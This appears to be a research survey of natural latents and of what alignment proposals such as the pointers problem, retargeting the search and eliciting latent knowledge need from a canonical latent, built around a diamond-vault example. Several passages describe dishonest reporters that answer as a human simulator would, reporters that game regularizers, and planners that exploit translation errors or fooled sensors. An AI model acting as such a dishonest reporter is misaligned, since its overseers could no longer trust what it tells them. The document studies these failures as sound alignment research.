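- Training with infinitesimal steps and no randomness preserves differences between the networks' initial weights.
- The networks may learn the same labels in different formats, such as rescaled coordinates.
- A network may get stuck at a solution that captures only part of the relationship between inputs and labels.
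- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lacks.
- The aligned solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training can't settle there.

Some of these failures affect only the geometry of the representation. In the aligned solution, the hidden layers drop every direction of the input that doesn't affect the predicted label, so the representation is minimal for this simple prediction problem. In Ziyin and Chuang's example with weight decay, the hidden layers drop the same directions but stretch the remaining ones by amounts that depend on the input format, so the networks are no longer aligned even though they keep the same information.

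### Similar representations can contain different information

A high alignment score doesn't guarantee that two networks share the same information. Suppose one network represents an input as (u, 0.1v) and another as (u, 0.1w), where u, v and w are independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their score on linear CKA, a standard measure based on inner products, is 0.9999. But the first representation contains no information about w, and the second contains none about v, which may be the variable a person cares about.

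Two networks can also share all their information for a trivial reason. When two transformers read the same prompt, the last state of each almost surely determines the prompt, and therefore the last state of the other, even before training. Alignment scores don't test whether a representation is a mediator or a redund, so they can't show that it is a natural latent.

Training runs can also differ in what they learn from the same data. Vakalis trained models that could learn a variable either from single frames or from changes over time. Near the point where the variable first became recoverable from changes over time, some runs represented it and others did not, even with the same architecture and data.

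Nayebi proves that when agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, their memories determine each other exactly, provided each memory merges all histories that call for the same confident bets. That condition is a form of minimality, which Nayebi assumes rather than derives from good performance. An agent that keeps a full transcript can have zero regret and still violate the condition.

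## What do alignment proposals need from a canonical latent?

Networks that predict equally well can still represent different things, and alignment proposals differ in how much of this variation they can tolerate. Suppose a company keeps a diamond in a vault that a machine runs. The machine may predict every sensor perfectly, but the company cares about the diamond, which is a latent in its own model of the vault. A proposal that relies on such a latent may need up to five premises:

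- The latent exists, meaning that something outside the person's head corresponds to the concept.
- It is unique.
- The machine represents it.
- People can locate it in the machine.
- It captures what people value.

### Values as functions of latents

Wentworth describes the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People value things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from their senses and never observe directly. They also care about the actual state of these things, so someone can want a missing friend to have lived happily even if they will never find out whether he did.

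Wentworth models a person as a Bayesian agent whose utility function takes inputs from latents in the agent's own model. These latents may match nothing outside that model. For example, if a person values the happiness of ghosts, an AI can't act on that value because ghosts don't exist. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but a better model may not define the inputs to the person's utility function.

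Asking people what they value doesn't solve the problem. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, they will give low ranks to those where mass graves are in the news. The AI may then learn to prefer massacres that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't work either, because they can't predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit people's model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern model. Watching people's choices isn't enough, because the AI can't learn from them how much people value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

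A solution would specify which functions of the machine's variables correspond to a person's latents, and detect when none do. Uniqueness matters because two equally good correspondences could imply different preferences for the person, which would leave the machine without a definite goal to pursue. If both imply the same preferences, the ambiguity is harmless.

### Hoping that training finds the concept

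In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers whether ordinary training could solve the problem without anyone specifying the correspondence. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but it has no variable for "tree". Neural networks often do have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes the information about an object that is relevant far away. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict would encode human values in a similarly simple way.

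The next step is to train the system on human feedback, which is always an imperfect proxy for what people value. A capable learner could model the feedback process, mistakes included. Wentworth hopes it will instead use the concept of human values it already has, because that is an easy way to predict the feedback. The feedback has to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced it, and he admits there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the first succeeds. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and his overall figure was about 10%, or half that in the long term.

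This approach doesn't require a unique encoding of human values, since any of a dozen possible encodings in the machine would work. But the feedback has to favour one of them over everything else that fits the feedback, and the method can't detect failure.

Wentworth later clarified that his 70% estimate was for whether the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction.

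### Connecting a search to a concept

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes connecting the concept to the machine's goal by hand. He assumes the machine has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can pursue any target. With good enough tools for reading networks, people could find both and set the search to pursue the concept. In the vault example, they would set it to keep the diamond at the location the machine's own model assigns to the vault.

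He expects that people would have to compose the target from the machine's concepts and repeat the operation as training continues. He also guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in a machine's concepts than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

This proposal doesn't need uniqueness either, because one faithful encoding is enough. But people have to locate that encoding precisely. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that a machine's concepts of the things people care about may exist but be very fuzzy. For example, a concept of "the diamond is in the vault" that works for ordinary burglaries may have no clear value when someone has ground the diamond to dust on its pedestal. A powerful search could select such a case.

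Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained systems contain a search that people can redirect. A chess program searches quickly because its rules of thumb are about winning. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, those rules and its endgame tables would be useless. Wentworth replied that a general method can generate rules of thumb for new goals. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which helps find a path between any two points. He also pointed out that people can take on almost any task, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

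Another commenter objected that the proposal is useless with weak tools. A tool that shows only that a machine is thinking about pathogens could warn a human overseer, but it couldn't be used to set a new goal.

### Asking the machine

The diamond example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Their machine has a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner, which chooses the sequence whose forecast people like best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One may protect the diamond, while another lets a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The two forecasts look the same, but the predictor would have had to account for the picture to make the second one. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal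 state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

People can label only the cases they understand, and at least two reporters fit those labels perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into the person's concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a position inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the forecast video, and gives that as its answer.

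In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, both reporters answer "yes" when the diamond is there. If the diamond is gone but still appears on camera, only the direct translator answers "no".

Training could favour the translator by penalizing complexity, because the simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a dictionary. But a larger predictor may need a larger dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator may eventually be simpler than the translator.

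Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that depend on later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor should compute that a theft has occurred before it computes what the camera will show. But a thief might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody could ever tell. The predictor would then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone, so a dishonest reporter could rely on an earlier stage than an honest one.

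A third idea is to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, since the translator distinguishes situations that look alike. The Alignment Research Center notes that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* asks for methods that work no matter how much the machine's variables differ from people's. The predictor can encode the diamond's position in any number of ways, so the latent doesn't have to be unique. Training only has to single out a reporter that answers correctly.

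The machine also doesn't need a concept of human values. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a person is safe and fed. They suggest that people could use the answers to choose which future versions of themselves to trust, and leave harder questions about value to those future selves. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

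However, the direct translator needs a predictor that tracks where the diamond is, and a minimal representation can make this less likely. Suppose a thief permanently rigs every sensor and then flips a coin to decide whether to take the diamond. Like the lamp in the sealed room, the outcome affects no later observation, so a minimal predictor doesn't track it and the direct translator has nothing to translate. *Is ELK enough?* argues that the translator could fail even when the machine's plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, because with some reasonable kinds of predictor it would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was.

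### Translating with natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's agreement theorem guarantees that a translation exists if the machine's latents are a mediator for two observables and the person's latent is a redund. A translation that works in both directions also requires the person's latent to be a mediator.

In the vault, let the observables be the camera and a scale under the pedestal. Suppose half of all past records correctly show an empty pedestal, and the other half show a diamond. In one of every 5,000 records that show a diamond, a thief has fooled both sensors with a fake. The two sensors always agree, so "the sensors show a diamond" is an exact natural latent. This latent is unique, but it is the wrong one for the company because it describes how the vault looks rather than whether the diamond is there.

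"The diamond is in the vault" is only an approximate redund, although its error is just 0.0014 bits per sensor. The two latents differ in one record in 10,000, so they count as nearly the same under a theorem that measures average error. A planner that searches for plans that look good may find the cases where they differ.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper raised the problem that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, and one of the authors agreed.

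The company might do better to choose as its observables two tests that someone could perform on the object itself, such as measuring its density and how well it conducts heat. Each test would almost determine whether the object is a diamond, even when the camera has been fooled. But the theorem requires the person and the machine to assign the same probabilities to the test results, and their probabilities are most likely to differ when the machine's plan is too complicated for the person to follow.

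### What the premises rest on

| Proposal | Latent exists | Unique | Machine represents it | People locate it | Captures values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the pointers problem | Yes, or its absence is detectable | Yes, unless the candidates agree about values | Its model must at least determine it | By a general rule | Yes |
| Alignment by default | Yes | No | In a simple form | No, training has to find it | Yes |
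| Retargeting the search | Yes | No | Yes | Precisely | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | For unambiguous questions | No | In any form | Through a trained reporter | Only indirectly |
| Translation by natural latents | Yes | Only for a two-way match | Its latents jointly determine it | Yes | Yes |

The theorems support uniqueness most strongly, but these alignment proposals seldom need it. Even that support depends on the person and the machine making the same predictions about the same observables.

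The theory provides a test for whether a canonical latent exists, but it gives no reason to expect that the concepts people value will pass. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" failed the exact test with the camera and the scale.

The agreement theorem supports the premise that the machine represents the latent if the machine's latents explain all the dependence between the observables. Nayebi's theorems support the premise only for distinctions that affect the machine's performance. The experiments that found belief states in transformers mostly used artificial sources.

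Theorems that help people locate a latent need much stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed latents and a representation with the right number of dimensions. Without these assumptions, locating a latent depends on progress in interpreting networks. No theorem addresses whether a latent captures what people value, so Wentworth's estimates of 70% and 85% are personal judgements.

### Objections and replies

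Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and shared its central hope, that concepts like "tree" and "window" might be as unavoidable as energy is in predicting a gas. Anyone who wants to predict the velocity of one gas particle in the distant future has to use the gas's energy or simulate the gas almost perfectly. Even a superintelligence with partial knowledge can't do much better than use the energy. But Soares thought that Wentworth's theorems didn't show that concepts like "tree" are unavoidable in this way.

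One of the theorems concerned infinitely many variables, and Soares could not get a useful finite version. He complained that it therefore did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. The later theorem about mediators and redunds avoids this problem because it applies to two observables and has explicit error bounds.

Soares also objected that Wentworth's extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary exists, when the important question is why small summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap". The agreement theorem doesn't fill it, because it also assumes that a suitable latent exists.

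Soares also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. The agreement theorem partly addresses this, because it allows the machine to use unfamiliar concepts as long as together they explain the chosen observables. But the person's concept may then be a complicated function of many of the machine's concepts.

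In the same year, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a longer critique. They separated the claims in Wentworth's research programme and found that no theorem supported several important ones. They also noted that the theorems didn't address how a mind encodes an abstraction, that the definitions depended on the choice of variables, and that there had been few experiments.

Wentworth accepted much of this and was already working on encoding. He had run some small experiments, but he wanted to find the right definitions before seeking convincing evidence. He later conceded that finite versions of the theorems were harder to find than he had expected.

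He disagreed about the choice of variables. Physical influences are local, so he thought the world strongly favours some divisions over others, and no sensible agent would use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information about all of them. The critic added that many overlapping local changes of variables can add up to a global one. The vault example also suggests that locality isn't enough, because the camera and the scale are in different places and their natural latent is still the wrong one.

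Some commenters doubt that the most ambitious targets are natural abstractions. One argued that the boundaries of concepts like "human values" depend partly on people's minds, so a machine with a different mind might draw them elsewhere. This is a problem for alignment by default, and for retargeting if the target is human values. It matters less for eliciting latent knowledge, which begins with questions about diamonds and cameras.

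Wentworth and Lorell do not present their results as ready to use. One of them wrote that the two planned to develop the theory of agency further first, and that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably very confused.

### Weaker requirements

Four weaker requirements could replace a canonical latent, and the diamond shows what each gives up.

Alignment proposals need a guarantee that the machine's latents determine whether the diamond is in the vault, but the answer need not determine the latents. The machine can track every carbon atom, so a huge number of its states may correspond to the same "yes".

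This gives up control over the distinctions that the person's concept ignores. For example, a machine told to keep the diamond in the vault could fill the vault with concrete.

Alignment proposals need a stated error bound. If the machine's latents perfectly explain why the camera and the scale agree, the bound in the approximate agreement theorem is the sum of the two redundancy errors, so at most 0.0027 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the diamond is there. When the best guess about a yes/no question is wrong with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is at least 2p bits. The best translation is therefore wrong at most 0.14% of the time, or about one in 730 cases.

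This is an average over cases like the past records. Suppose a planner draws N plans whose outcomes have the same distribution as those records, and keeps the one it ranks highest. The translation can be wrong about that plan only if it is wrong about at least one of the N plans, which has a probability of at most Np. This bound is 1.4% for 10 plans and 14% for 100, and beyond about 730 plans it guarantees nothing. An error bound therefore protects against a planner that searches widely only if the error is small enough for the number of plans the planner considers.

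A latent can be defined relative to a class of questions. People could list the questions they care about and treat two of the machine's states as equivalent if every question has the same answer in both. If the questions have definite answers, this grouping is unique. The single question "Is there a diamond in the vault?" sorts the states into two groups.

A thief who replaces the diamond with another real one doesn't change the answer. An owner who cares about the swap must also ask, "Is it the same diamond as yesterday?" Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone secretly replaces a chair with one that looks the same. They accept that it can be unclear whether an object remains the same when someone replaces it piece by piece, but they want the machine to distinguish an untouched chair from a replacement chosen to match it.

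The list leaves out any distinction that nobody thought to ask about. It also doesn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, since both can answer every question on it.

An alignment proposal can require a goal to hold under every admissible latent. The company could keep every reporter that fits the labelled cases and approve a plan only if they all report that the diamond will stay in the vault. It wouldn't have to know which reporter is the direct translator. If the direct translator is among them, this rule rejects any plan for which the predictor represents the diamond as disappearing, including the plan with the picture in front of the camera, which the human simulator would approve.

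This approach rejects some good plans. If the lights fail while the diamond is safe, the human simulator may report that the diamond is gone, which vetoes the plan. A reader of Christiano and colleagues' report suggested something similar: training many different translations and investigating whenever any of them reports a problem. One of the authors replied that this works only if training doesn't reward a translation for raising false alarms or for being different.

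The length of the list matters. If it includes every function that fits the labels, then for any plan outside the labelled cases, at least one function will output "no", so the company can never approve anything new.

*Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* examines whether an automatic method could produce a cautious reporter that still answers some new cases. If so, people could add those cases to the training data and repeat the process to get better and better reporters. According to the essay, this conclusion is hard to avoid without denying that such a method is possible, though there is no formal proof of impossibility.

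A commenter gave a simpler argument. Suppose two possible worlds have the same labelled cases, but a new plan keeps the diamond safe in only one of them. If a reporter gets the same information in both worlds and must never give a false "yes", it has to reject the plan in both. Approving the plan in the safe world requires something besides the labels to rule out the other world, such as knowledge of how the predictor works.
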